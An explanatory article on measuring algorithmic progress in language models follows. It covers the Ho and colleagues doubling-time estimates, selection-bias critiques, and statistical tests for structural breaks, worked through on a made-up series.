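# Structural breaks between pre-2020 language model progress and frontier reasoning-model progress

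## What would count as a structural break in language-model progress?

A language model is a computer program that takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions fit a large body of real text. Language models have improved enormously since 2012 because developers have used far more computation for training and researchers have found methods that get more out of each unit of computation. Researchers call the improvement in methods algorithmic progress. The best-known estimate of its speed is based largely on recurrent networks, early transformers and models of GPT-2's generation. Training has changed a good deal since then. If the speed of algorithmic progress changed with it, and the change lasted, statisticians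 would call that a structural break.

### Compute, loss and the two stages of training

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the common approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

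Loss measures the average error of a model's predictions, so lower is better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over all tokens in a test text. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of 5% has a loss of about 3.0; at 5.5%, the loss is about 2.9. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. A loss of 3.0 means a perplexity of about 20, the same uncertainty as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Loss is also called "cross-entropy" or "log-perplexity".

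In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. All later training is called post-training. To make InstructGPT, introduced in 2022, OpenAI trained a pretrained model further on examples of people following instructions, then rewarded it for answers scored highly by a second model trained to predict human preferences. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimate that this further training took roughly 0.31% as much compute as the original training. Training by reward is called reinforcement learning, and developers now use much more of it. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, lists solving science problems and writing code among the skills that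 models learn at this stage, and notes that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage.

### What "twice as efficient" means

Ho and colleagues call one algorithm twice as good as another if it achieves the same result with half the compute. Suppose an old method needs 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a loss of 3.0, as in the example above. A researcher changes the architecture and reaches the same loss with a model of the same size trained on 10 billion tokens instead of 20 billion. That run takes 0.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the new method is twice as efficient, at least at that loss.

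She could also use the full 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to get a lower loss. The new method might reach 2.9, where the old one would have needed 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. (The numbers are invented but realistic. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, loss falls roughly as compute to the power of −1/20, so doubling compute lowers it from 3.0 to 2.9.) Davidson and colleagues use this second comparison to define an innovation's compute-equivalent gain. One measures performance at compute C with and without the innovation, estimates the compute C′ at which the old method would match the better result, and divides C′ by C, which gives 2 in this example.

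Effective compute is training compute multiplied by all the algorithmic gains so far. The researcher's run of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP has an effective compute of 2.4 × 10²⁰, measured in units of the old method, and a second innovation of the same size would make it 4.8 × 10²⁰. The doubling time is how long algorithmic progress alone takes to double effective compute, or equivalently to halve the compute needed for a fixed performance. Ho and colleagues estimate it at about eight months. Some authors use a yearly multiple instead. A doubling time of eight months is about 2.8× a year, six months is 4× and four months is 8×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post, compares three published rates and gives halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months.

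However, a method's gain, such as 2-fold, depends on the older method used as the baseline (the reference algorithm) and often on scale. Ho and colleagues calculated that adopting the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data cut the compute developers needed by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 for models the size of PaLM, a far larger Google model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the field's overall progress also looks much smaller at small compute budgets than at large ones.

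### From recurrent networks to reasoning models

The best language models of 2012 were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running summary of it. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, they struggled to form coherent sentences. By about 2016 the strong models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), recurrent networks with added components that control what the summary keeps and drops. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which has no running summary. Each token can draw directly on every earlier one, and training can process a whole passage in parallel. OpenAI used this design for GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020). GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

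Up to this point, a new model was mostly a new pretraining run. InstructGPT and ChatGPT, both from 2022, made instruction tuning a standard step. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. That date is convenient for a before-and-after comparison, but Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that written-out reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more inference compute (the computation a finished model uses to answer) all arrived within the same few months. A break at that date would not by itself show what caused it.

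### Level shifts and slope changes

If algorithms improve at a steady exponential rate, their progress makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log₂ E = a + t/T

E is the efficiency relative to some starting date, t is the time in months, a is the height of the line and T is the doubling time. A structural break is a lasting change in a or T. One unusually good model is not a break, because real models scatter around the line. A change in a is a level shift, where the line jumps and then continues at its old slope, while a change in T is a slope change.

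This example compares two possible breaks that occur on the same day, when training efficiency has been doubling every eight months. In the first, a new technique immediately makes training eight times as efficient, and the old pace then resumes. In the second, there is no immediate jump, but the doubling time falls to four months. Efficiency relative to its level just before the break then changes as follows.

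| Years after the break | No break | Level shift (8× at once) | Slope change (8 months to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 23 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| 3 | 23 | 181 | 512 |
| 5 | 181 | 1,448 | 32,768 |

The two histories agree exactly at the end of year two, so an analyst with data only from that point and from just before the break could not tell them apart. But the forecasts for year five differ by a factor of about 23.

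Actual jumps are harder to recognise than the one in the table, because a new technique takes time to spread and reach full scale. Until it does, a level shift looks just like a slope change. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong post, interprets recent progress this way. In the commenter's account, developers were rapidly raising the compute for reinforcement learning towards the amount they use for pretraining, and the speed-up might stop once the two were level. The older trend would then resume, shifted forward by less than a year, and a line fitted only to the catch-up period would forecast far too much progress.

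### Three questions that are easy to confuse

So far, "progress" has meant efficiency at a fixed loss. People often mean something else when they say that progress has sped up, and they use those words for at least three different claims.

One claim is that pretraining efficiency now improves at a different rate, meaning that its doubling time, as defined above, has changed. A faster fall in loss is not enough to establish this, since a developer can also lower loss by buying more chips. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 of its models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), at the evaluation organisation METR, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss on OpenAI's test data fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. If this lasts, it is a slope change in loss. Showing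 a change in efficiency also requires the training compute used for each model.

Another claim is that the rate at which capabilities improve has changed. Capabilities are measured by finished models' results on tests of mathematics or programming, or by the length of the tasks they can complete. These measures reflect the combined effects of training compute, pretraining methods, post-training and inference compute, so they can accelerate while pretraining efficiency follows its earlier trend. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

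That pair also raises a separate doubt about whether loss still measures what matters. Based on OpenAI's figures, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who published the figures, wants developers to use loss as a shared safety metric. But *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that he lists advances outside pretraining among the metric's weaknesses. In this case the link between loss and usefulness breaks, which can happen even if the trend in loss efficiency continues unchanged.

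The drawback of a broader measure is that the result depends on the choice of test, so no single number can summarize it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT's extra training was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 3,900-fold for following instructions and more than 130-fold on some other language benchmarks, but gave no benefit on many others.

Confusing these claims can make a break appear where there is none. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) contrasts the older rate of about 3× a year with 16× to 60× a year for models from 2023 to 2025. Part of that gap may be a real change in slope. But the newer figure also includes post-training, uses capability scores instead of loss, and follows only the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. These differences would produce some of the gap even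 if the pace of progress had never changed.

### Why the rate matters to forecasters

Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. Over five years, effective compute grows 181-fold if it doubles every eight months and 32,768-fold if it doubles every four, even without additional chips. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of around $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4. At constant hardware prices, five years of progress would cut the cost of matching GPT-4 to about $276,000 at the slower rate and about $1,500 at the faster one. These figures are only arithmetic, and Ho and colleagues caution against taking them literally because they found no compelling evidence that extremely small models can match much larger ones by combining every modern innovation.

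The rate also bears on what drives progress. In an article by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, Lukas Finnveden, then a research fellow at the funder Open Philanthropy, took the eight-month estimate to mean that growing compute would remain the larger cause of progress as long as budgets rose at least fourfold a year. A doubling time of four months, or 8× a year, would reverse that comparison, and a slowdown in chip purchases would then slow AI much less. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions several current disputes that depend on this rate, including when human-level general AI will arrive, whether automated AI research would set off a runaway acceleration, and how the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1 within months on less training compute.

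The question also matters to regulators, because some proposals for controlling dangerous AI apply only to training runs above a compute threshold. As algorithms improve, runs below the threshold can produce models that once required runs above it, so the threshold has to come down. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports published estimates of this improvement ranging from 3× to 60× a year, and warns that training may eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. How soon that could happen depends on which estimate is right and whether that rate continues.

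## How fast did algorithms improve from recurrent networks to early GPT models?

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to rerun old and new methods and compare the compute they need. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition by re-implementing popular open-source models. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 15 months. They also reported a language result, cited by Ho and colleagues, in which a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 recurrent network on an English-to-French translation test with 61 times less compute, a halving roughly every six months.

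Reruns take a lot of work, and each covers only the designs that someone rebuilds. In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu instead fitted a statistical formula to published results for image classifiers, and estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months. Both then joined Ho in applying the method to language models, which produced the eight-month doubling time that most later work takes as its starting point.

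### The models behind the estimate

Ho and colleagues gathered about 410 language models from 226 papers and evaluated another 25 or so themselves. Each model had a perplexity score on at least one of three standard texts. Penn Treebank, the oldest, is a small collection of newspaper text. According to NLP-progress' *Language modeling*, which tracks results in the field, it has 929,000 words for training and 82,000 for testing, all in lower case without punctuation, and a vocabulary of only 10,000 words. WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 consist of Wikipedia articles. They share a test set, but WikiText-103 has far more training text. Because researchers had reported scores on these texts for years, an LSTM from 2016 and a transformer from 2022 can appear on the same chart.

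The fit also required each model's publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data. About 231 models had all of these. (The counts in the paper do not quite agree. Ho and colleagues write that they dropped about 50 more by keeping at most three models per paper, but elsewhere they count 103 transformers and 127 other models, which again makes 230.)

The paper gives no breakdown of its models by year, stating only that data are relatively sparse before 2017, so the number from before 2020 is uncertain. Other details suggest that older designs and small models dominate. The 127 non-transformers are largely recurrent networks such as LSTMs, and 90% of the models with known training compute used less than about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 1.7 training tokens per parameter, took roughly 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or 28 times that amount. The data run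 to 2023, but very few of the models are as large as the best models of 2020.

Ho and colleagues left out models that look up text in an external store, models shrunk after training, designs found by automated search, "cache" models that reuse recently seen words, and distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs. They expected these to scale differently because they can change the best balance between parameters and data. The analysis also excludes models like GPT-4 because it requires a parameter count, which OpenAI had not disclosed for GPT-4.

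### From a scaling law to a doubling time

The analysis starts from a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 in their work on the Chinchilla model:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As before, L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the minimum loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. The next term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the last is the extra loss from limited data. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from results. The larger α and β are, the faster the loss above E falls as the model and the dataset grow.

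Nothing in this formula depends on when someone trained the model. Ho and colleagues bring in the date by assuming that better algorithms act like extra parameters and extra data. A billion tokens in 2020 then do the work of several billion in 2016. They let this "effective" model size and "effective" data grow exponentially, which gives

L = E + (A/N^α) · e^(−α_year · t) + (B/D^β) · e^(−β_year · t)

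where t is the time in years since a reference date, and α_year and β_year measure how fast each of the two terms shrinks through progress alone.

The doubling time for effective data, T_D, is how long a developer would have to wait for better algorithms to help as much as doubling the data. Doubling D multiplies the data term by 2^(−β), and waiting t years multiplies it by e^(−β_year · t), so the two are equal when t = T_D = (β/β_year) ln 2. Similarly, the doubling time for effective parameters is T_N = (α/α_year) ln 2. Compute is about 6ND, so the two growth rates add, and the doubling time for effective compute, T_C, is given by 1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D.

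In their preprint of March 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated β = 0.040, β_year = 0.036, α = 0.068 and α_year = 0.004. Those values give

T_D = (0.040/0.036) × 0.693 = 0.77 years, or 9.2 months

T_N = (0.068/0.004) × 0.693 = 11.8 years

T_C = 1/(1/0.77 + 1/11.8) = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months

The preprint's headline figure is slightly lower, at 8.4 months (2.7× a year), because it is the median of 100 refits, each to a random resample of the models.

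The fit does not really support the split these numbers imply, with almost all the progress coming from using data better and hardly any from using parameters better. The 95% intervals for α_year and β_year both include zero. In the resamples, one tends to be high when the other is low, so only their combined effect is reasonably stable.

Ho and colleagues chose their formula from 15 structures, each tried with six settings for regularisation, a penalty that discourages overfitting. They tested each version by holding out each model in turn, fitting the formula to the rest, and predicting the held-out model's loss. The version they preferred gives each test text its own A and B, uses the same exponents and yearly rates for all three texts, and sets E to zero. It explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out results.

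Model size (N) and dataset size (D) already predict most of a model's loss. In the version of the paper published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Ho and colleagues report the prediction errors of every formula they tried. Their preferred formula had a mean squared error of about 0.048, compared with about 0.063 for one that assumed no algorithmic progress. The yearly terms clearly help, but the estimate of progress depends on the variation in loss that N and D don't explain.

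### Why the two versions give different intervals

Both versions of the abstract give a halving time of about eight months. The preprint has a 95% interval of around 5 to 14 months, and the NeurIPS version has a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months. The widths seem reversed, since a 90% interval should be narrower than a 95% interval.

Most of the difference comes from a change in what the interval describes. The 5 to 14 month interval comes from the preferred formula alone, so it reflects the uncertainty from having a limited sample of models. The 2 to 22 month interval pools estimates from many formulas, so it also includes uncertainty about which formula is right. Ho and colleagues also corrected errors in their data and changed how they pool estimates. The preprint used the ten best combinations of formula and regularisation setting, so the same formula could count several times. The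 later version counts each formula once, at its best setting.

The table compares like with like. It gives doubling times in months, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Preprint, March 2024 | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) |
| Pooled across formulas | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) |

The "eight months" in the NeurIPS abstract is therefore closer to the pooled estimate than to the preferred one, which had dropped to 6.1 months. The preferred rate rose from 2.7× to 3.9× per year because of a very small change in the fit. The estimate of β fell from 0.040 to 0.030, or by about one standard error. Because β is in the numerator of T_D, cutting it by a quarter also cuts the doubling time for data by a quarter.

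An interval of 2 to 22 months corresponds to improvements of between 64× and about 1.5× a year. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fast end, but nearly all the later estimates that people contrast with the old rate, from 3× to 60× a year, fall within this range.

Ho and colleagues also tried a check that needs no scaling law. They picked a level of loss, found models from different years that reached it, and measured how quickly the compute required fell. In the preprint, this gave halving times of 14.9 months for models matching Megatron-LM's loss, 5.9 months for GPT-2's and 6.9 months for Gopher's. The NeurIPS version gives 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and 16.6 months for ALiBi, a research transformer. Both are longer than 11.3 months, the upper end of the preferred formula's 90% interval. Each comparison uses only a handful of models, mostly from 2019 onwards, and the result depends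 heavily on the chosen level of loss, so Ho and colleagues do not rely on it. But the results do not suggest that the true halving time was much shorter than eight months.

### The 22,000-fold gain

If effective compute doubles every 7.5 months, it doubles a little over 14 times in nine years and grows about 22,000-fold. This is the most widely quoted number from the study by Ho and colleagues. It covers 2014 to 2023 because the earliest model whose training compute they knew dates from 2014, although *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the period as 2012 to 2023. The number is very sensitive to the doubling time. Over the same nine years, the gain would be about 7,400-fold at the preprint's 8.4 months and about 210,000-fold at the later estimate of 6.1 months.

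Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold gain, and Ho and colleagues write that their data don't contain even a 10,000-fold one. They think this is unsurprising, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose an old model took 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, which is near the low end of their dataset. To show a 22,000-fold gain, a modern model would have to match it with 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP, enough to train a million-parameter network on fewer than three million tokens. Researchers seldom publish training runs that small. The other way to see the gain would be to find an early recurrent network trained with an enormous amount of compute, but probably nobody built one.

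The missing observation does not refute the number, but it means the number comes from extending a fitted curve far beyond any pair of models anyone has compared. The extension also ignores the effect of scale, and the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small compute budgets.

### How much of the improvement came from compute

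Over the same nine years, Ho and colleagues put the growth in physical compute at about a million-fold. Multiplied by 22,000, this makes effective compute grow 22-billion-fold, with 58% of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, coming from compute. (The pace they cite, a doubling every six months, would in fact give about 260,000-fold. The share would then be 56%.)

The paper also estimates how much of the actual improvement in perplexity came from compute and how much came from algorithms. This is harder because the effects do not simply add up. Suppose that more compute alone would cut perplexity from 100 to 60, better algorithms alone would cut it to 80, and both together would cut it to 50. If compute comes first, it gets credit for 40 points and algorithms get 10. If algorithms come first, they get 20 and compute gets 30. A Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages each source's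 credit over the possible orders. In this invented example, compute gets 35 of the 50 points, or 70%.

Ho and colleagues divided the gains between pairs of well-known models among four factors: more parameters, more data, and better use of each. They concluded that 60% to 95% of the gains came from scaling up compute and 5% to 40% from algorithms. These ranges reflect variation across the pairs and are not confidence intervals. In the preprint, algorithms account for about 41% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, about 19% from the same recurrent network to GPT-3, and only 5% from a 2018 transformer to GPT-2.

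Ho and colleagues prefer to explain this by a sharp rise in compute spending from around 2018, rather than by algorithmic progress running out by 2019. Their test for a change of pace also showed no clear slowdown after the transformer arrived. A more basic limitation of the method is that algorithms enter the preferred formula only through the date. The step from an LSTM to a transformer two years later is therefore assigned two years of average progress, however good the transformer was. This means the Shapley shares show what a steady trend would imply for each pair, and don't measure the actual gains from GPT-2's design changes.

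### What the estimate leaves out, and what it lets in

Ho and colleagues deliberately exclude post-training improvements, including better fine-tuning, prompts that make a model reason step by step, and methods that let a finished model search for an answer. The eight-month figure therefore doesn't reflect the training that set InstructGPT and ChatGPT apart from GPT-3, even though both appeared before the data end in 2023. It also doesn't reflect any other change that makes a model more useful but no better at predicting Wikipedia articles or old newspaper text.

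However, the estimate also includes gains from better data and from changes in how models divide up text, which few people would call algorithms. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment on a 1.3-billion-parameter copy of GPT-3, in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text, without enlarging the dataset, cut WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. Switching from whole words to pieces of words cut the perplexity of one LSTM by about 30%. In their main estimate, a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so each of these changes was worth more than three average years. They expect the improvement in data to affect only a small number of models. They think the switch to pieces of words probably shows up as a one-time change that could exaggerate progress from the first GPT onwards.

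Models also came to process longer passages at once, which makes the next word easier to predict. Ho and colleagues estimate that this could have reduced loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as everything they count as algorithmic progress. They did not control for passage length, and they suggest that its increase is partly a form of algorithmic progress.

Adding a term for vocabulary size to Ho and colleagues' model gives a doubling time of 8.0 months in the preprint and 5.5 in the NeurIPS version, close to the main results. The definition of training data matters more. The main analysis counts the size of the dataset, even if the model trains on it many times. Counting the repeated passes in various ways gives median doubling times from 3.5 to 9.2 months in the preprint and from 1.7 to 5.8 months in the later version. One of the later fits has an interval from below zero to 20 months,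 so the progress it estimates is not statistically significant. Ho and colleagues have good reasons to distrust this fit, because some papers report hundreds of passes through the same text, and a model learns very little from the later passes.

### Did better algorithms go with bigger budgets?

Algorithms improved and compute budgets grew throughout the period, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the two effects hard to separate. This overlap alone makes the estimate imprecise but doesn't bias it. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) raises a different problem, which comes from differences between developers in the same year.

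The formula gives every developer the same algorithms at a given date. In reality, some are ahead. Whitfill adds a term, ε, for how far a developer's methods are ahead of or behind the average for that date. If one ignores the floor and the limits of model size, the true relationship becomes

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year · t − βε

Ho and colleagues cannot observe ε, so their fit omits it. This can bias the fit because ε is related to D. Developers decide how much data to use after learning from small experiments how good their methods are.

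If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, perhaps because the same engineering skill produces both, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to data, and β comes out too high. Since the rate of progress is β_year/β, progress then looks slower than it was. If developers with better methods instead use less data, β comes out too low and progress looks faster than it was. Whitfill's example is a company that can already beat its rival with a modest dataset and has no reason to pay for a larger one. Whitfill proves that, under mild conditions, the bias in the estimated rate of progress always has the opposite sign to the correlation between ε and the amount of data. It is hard to know which sign the correlation has in practice.

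The effect could be large. Whitfill ran simulations with the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues and a known rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% with a correlation of 0.5 and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. In the second case, effective data that doubled every 18 months or so would appear to double every nine, which is about the preprint's estimate. The exact numbers depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

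The one piece of evidence about the direction of the bias comes from controlled experiments, in which researchers keep the algorithm fixed and vary only the scale. These experiments put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. If selection explains the whole gap, Ho and colleagues overstated progress by a factor of about nine. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites the critique as a possible tenfold reduction and does not mention that the bias could also go the other way. Whitfill calls the figure "very much a first-pass argument" and notes that the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons.

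One such reason is the floor, E. The exponent of 0.37 describes how quickly the loss above the floor falls, whereas Ho and colleagues set the floor to zero, so their 0.04 applies to the whole loss. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 and the floor is 1.9, the value that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses in its experiments. Only 1.1 of the loss can shrink, and an exponent of 0.37 on this part acts like an exponent of about 0.14 on the total, which is three or four times 0.04. Ho and colleagues got similar doubling times when they refit their formula with a floor, but the fitted floor was close to zero, so the refit is inconclusive. They suspect that the range of compute in their data also lowered the exponent. A ninefold error would also mean that effective data doubled only about every seven years, which is hard to reconcile with the 12 to 17 months in the later version of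 their direct comparison. Some overstatement is plausible, but a ninefold overstatement seems too large.

Their other robustness checks do not address this problem. For instance, allowing for the similarity between models from the same paper changes the doubling time to 8.1 months in the preprint and 4.5 months in the NeurIPS version. But every check uses the same published models, whose developers chose their own budgets, so none can show whether better methods went with larger or smaller datasets. Whitfill suggests experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. Another option is to find an outside event that changed how much compute developers had but not the quality of their methods.

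The bias would matter less for detecting a structural break if it had stayed constant, because it would then distort the old and new rates in the same direction, but it may have changed. If the developers with the best methods now also have the largest budgets, the same fit applied to newer models would understate progress and could hide a real acceleration. If many of the most efficient developers now work with small budgets, the fit could show an acceleration that never happened.

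## How can a break be detected with so few models?

Economists have tested for structural breaks since at least 1960, mostly in long, regular series such as quarterly national output. Records of AI progress are short, irregular and noisy. The same tests still apply, but some require the analyst to know more beforehand than others, and this matters a great deal when there are few models.

### When the date is fixed in advance

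The economist Gregory Chow's test of 1960 needs a suspected break date that the analyst chose without looking at the data. She fits one straight line to all the points, then separate lines to the points before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether they fit better than chance would explain. In the notation of Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, slightly simplified, the statistic is

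F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/k] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(n − 2k)]

S is the sum of the squared distances between the points and the single line. S₁ and S₂ are the same sums for the two separate lines, n is the number of points, and k is the number of parameters in each line (here 2, a height and a slope).

Take a made-up series of twelve models released six months apart. Each number is the base-2 logarithm of training efficiency, so an increase of 1 is one doubling:

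0.1, 0.7, 1.8, 2.2, 3.3, 4.0, 4.6, 5.5, 6.7, 7.4, 8.3, 9.1

Suppose the analyst decided beforehand to test for a break after the sixth model. The single line gives S = 0.304, and the separate lines give S₁ = 0.107 and S₂ = 0.068. Then

F = [(0.304 − 0.107 − 0.068)/2] / [(0.107 + 0.068)/8] ≈ 2.9

The fitted doubling time falls from 7.6 months to 6.6, but with twelve points and no break, noise alone would produce an F statistic this large about 11% of the time. Reporting a break at the 5% level would require an F above 4.46, so this result is too weak to report one.

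Even a significant result would not confirm that the break happened on the date tested. Zivot simulated 200 observations in which the slope changed halfway through. The F statistic was 374 when testing for a break at the true date, but it was also 11 when testing a quarter of the way through and 18 at three-quarters, both far above the usual threshold.

### When the data choose the date

Usually nobody knows the date of the break, so the natural response is to try every date. These are the values of F for every split of the made-up series that leaves at least three models on each side.

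| Break after model | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 0.9 |

The best date for the break is after the eighth model. An ordinary F table gives a 3.7% probability of a result this strong if nothing changed, but that figure assumes only one date was tested. The analyst tested seven, so the probability that at least one would do this well by luck could be as high as 7 × 3.7%, or 26%.

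The Quandt-Andrews test, also called the sup-F test, corrects for searching over break dates by comparing the largest F found with the largest F that a series without a break would produce. Andrews (1993) developed the large-sample theory in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*. The usual F distribution doesn't apply because the break date is a parameter that exists only if there was a break. In a correction to that paper, Andrews (2003) gives a 5% threshold equivalent to F = 5.86 for two parameters when the search skips the first and last 15% of the data, compared with a large-sample threshold of 3.00 for a date fixed in advance. The search in the table skips a quarter of the data at each end, which lowers the threshold to 5.39, but the largest F in the table, 5.1, is still below it.

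The choice of date also changes what kind of break the analyst appears to find. Splitting the data after the sixth model gives a slope change, while splitting after the eighth gives a one-time jump in efficiency of about a third, with nearly equal doubling times on either side (7.8 and 7.4 months). The two can lead to very different forecasts, as the earlier example of a level shift and a slope change showed.

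Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, measured how searching the data for a break date affects the test for a break. Many economists believed that the trend in US output had broken, perhaps with the oil shock of 1973. Christiano simulated 1,000 histories of 158 quarters, all with an unbroken trend. An analyst who picked the date with the largest F statistic in each history and used the standard 5% threshold of 3.1 would have found a break in 98% of them. The correct threshold was 10.2. The largest F in the real data was 6.14. According to the standard table, an F at least that large has a 0.3% probability if there is no break, but after allowing for the search, the probability was over 40%.

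A search for a break date can also be informal. Christiano points out that someone who tests a single date may have chosen it after looking at a chart or listening to a colleague who had. September 2024 is a reasonable date to test because OpenAI released o1 that month, which is a reason outside the data. But an analyst who proposes it today has probably seen charts of what happened next.

Small samples also make tests for a break less reliable. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, tests for a break in a forecasting equation for US output, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. Andrews's large-sample theory gives a p-value of 0.8%, but a bootstrap, which uses the actual data to simulate many series without a break, gives 10.6%. Hansen adds that the published thresholds assume the explanatory variables behave the same way throughout. A time variable violates that assumption because it always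 rises, and so does a sudden rise in compute budgets like the one around 2018. Simulated thresholds are therefore safer than published ones for AI data.

### Allowing for more than one break

Language model progress may have broken several times, with the transformer, with reasoning models, and perhaps again in 2026. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed methods for finding multiple breaks. An analyst can search for all the dates at once, choosing the combination with the smallest sum of squared errors, or she can find one break, split the series there, and test each part again. Hansen notes that if there are two breaks and the analyst looks for only one, she will still find one of them given a large enough sample.

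But each additional break adds more quantities to estimate from the same data. Three separate lines, each with a slope and an intercept, and two break dates make eight quantities, which is too many for twelve models.

Segmented regression is more economical because the lines must join, so each break adds only a bend and its location. To choose the number of bends, analysts often use the Bayesian information criterion:

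BIC = n ln(S/n) + p ln n

Here p is the number of fitted parameters, and a lower BIC is better. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second rises as parameters are added. Epoch AI fits eight curves to capability data, including one of this kind.

In the made-up series, the best bend is at the seventh model, where the doubling time falls from 7.7 months to 6.7. The bend lowers BIC's first term by 6.0 and raises the penalty by 2 × ln 12, or 5.0. BIC therefore favors a break by about one point, even though the sup-F test was not significant at the 5% level. The results can differ because the test limits false alarms to 5%, while BIC selects the better-supported description however narrow the margin. A one-point margin corresponds to odds of only about 1.7 to 1. Because joined lines cannot represent a jump, the fit may also have turned a level shift into a slope change.

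### Predicting the models that came later

Another approach is to fit competing curves to the older models only and check which one best predicts the newer ones. A more flexible curve then has no automatic advantage, because the newer models were not used to fit it.

A line fitted to the first eight made-up models underestimates all four later ones, by 0.37 to 0.52 doublings. The version of Chow's test for forecast errors that Zivot gives does not detect a break at the 5% level, since F = 2.1 is below the threshold of 4.5. The four misses can be in the same direction without a break because all four forecasts come from the same line, and if its slope is slightly too low, they will all be too low.

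Results also depend on where the analyst divides the data. In Zivot's simulated series with a slope change at the midpoint, the forecast test gives an F of 9.1 when the line is fitted to only the first half. F drops to 1.5 when the line is fitted to the first seven-eighths, because that portion includes many observations from after the break. Hansen and Timmermann (2011; a different Hansen) show that choosing the split after seeing the results can more than triple the rate of false positives.

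In a later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined real models' scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. A straight line fitted to the leading models up to September 2024 slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. Ho and colleagues say they chose that date because reasoning models were about to appear, so the comparison is a useful illustration but a weak test.

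### Why AI data are harder than national accounts

Christiano had 158 quarterly observations of output and could not establish a break. OpenAI's published pretraining losses cover 13 models. Larger datasets exist, but they contain less independent information than their size suggests.

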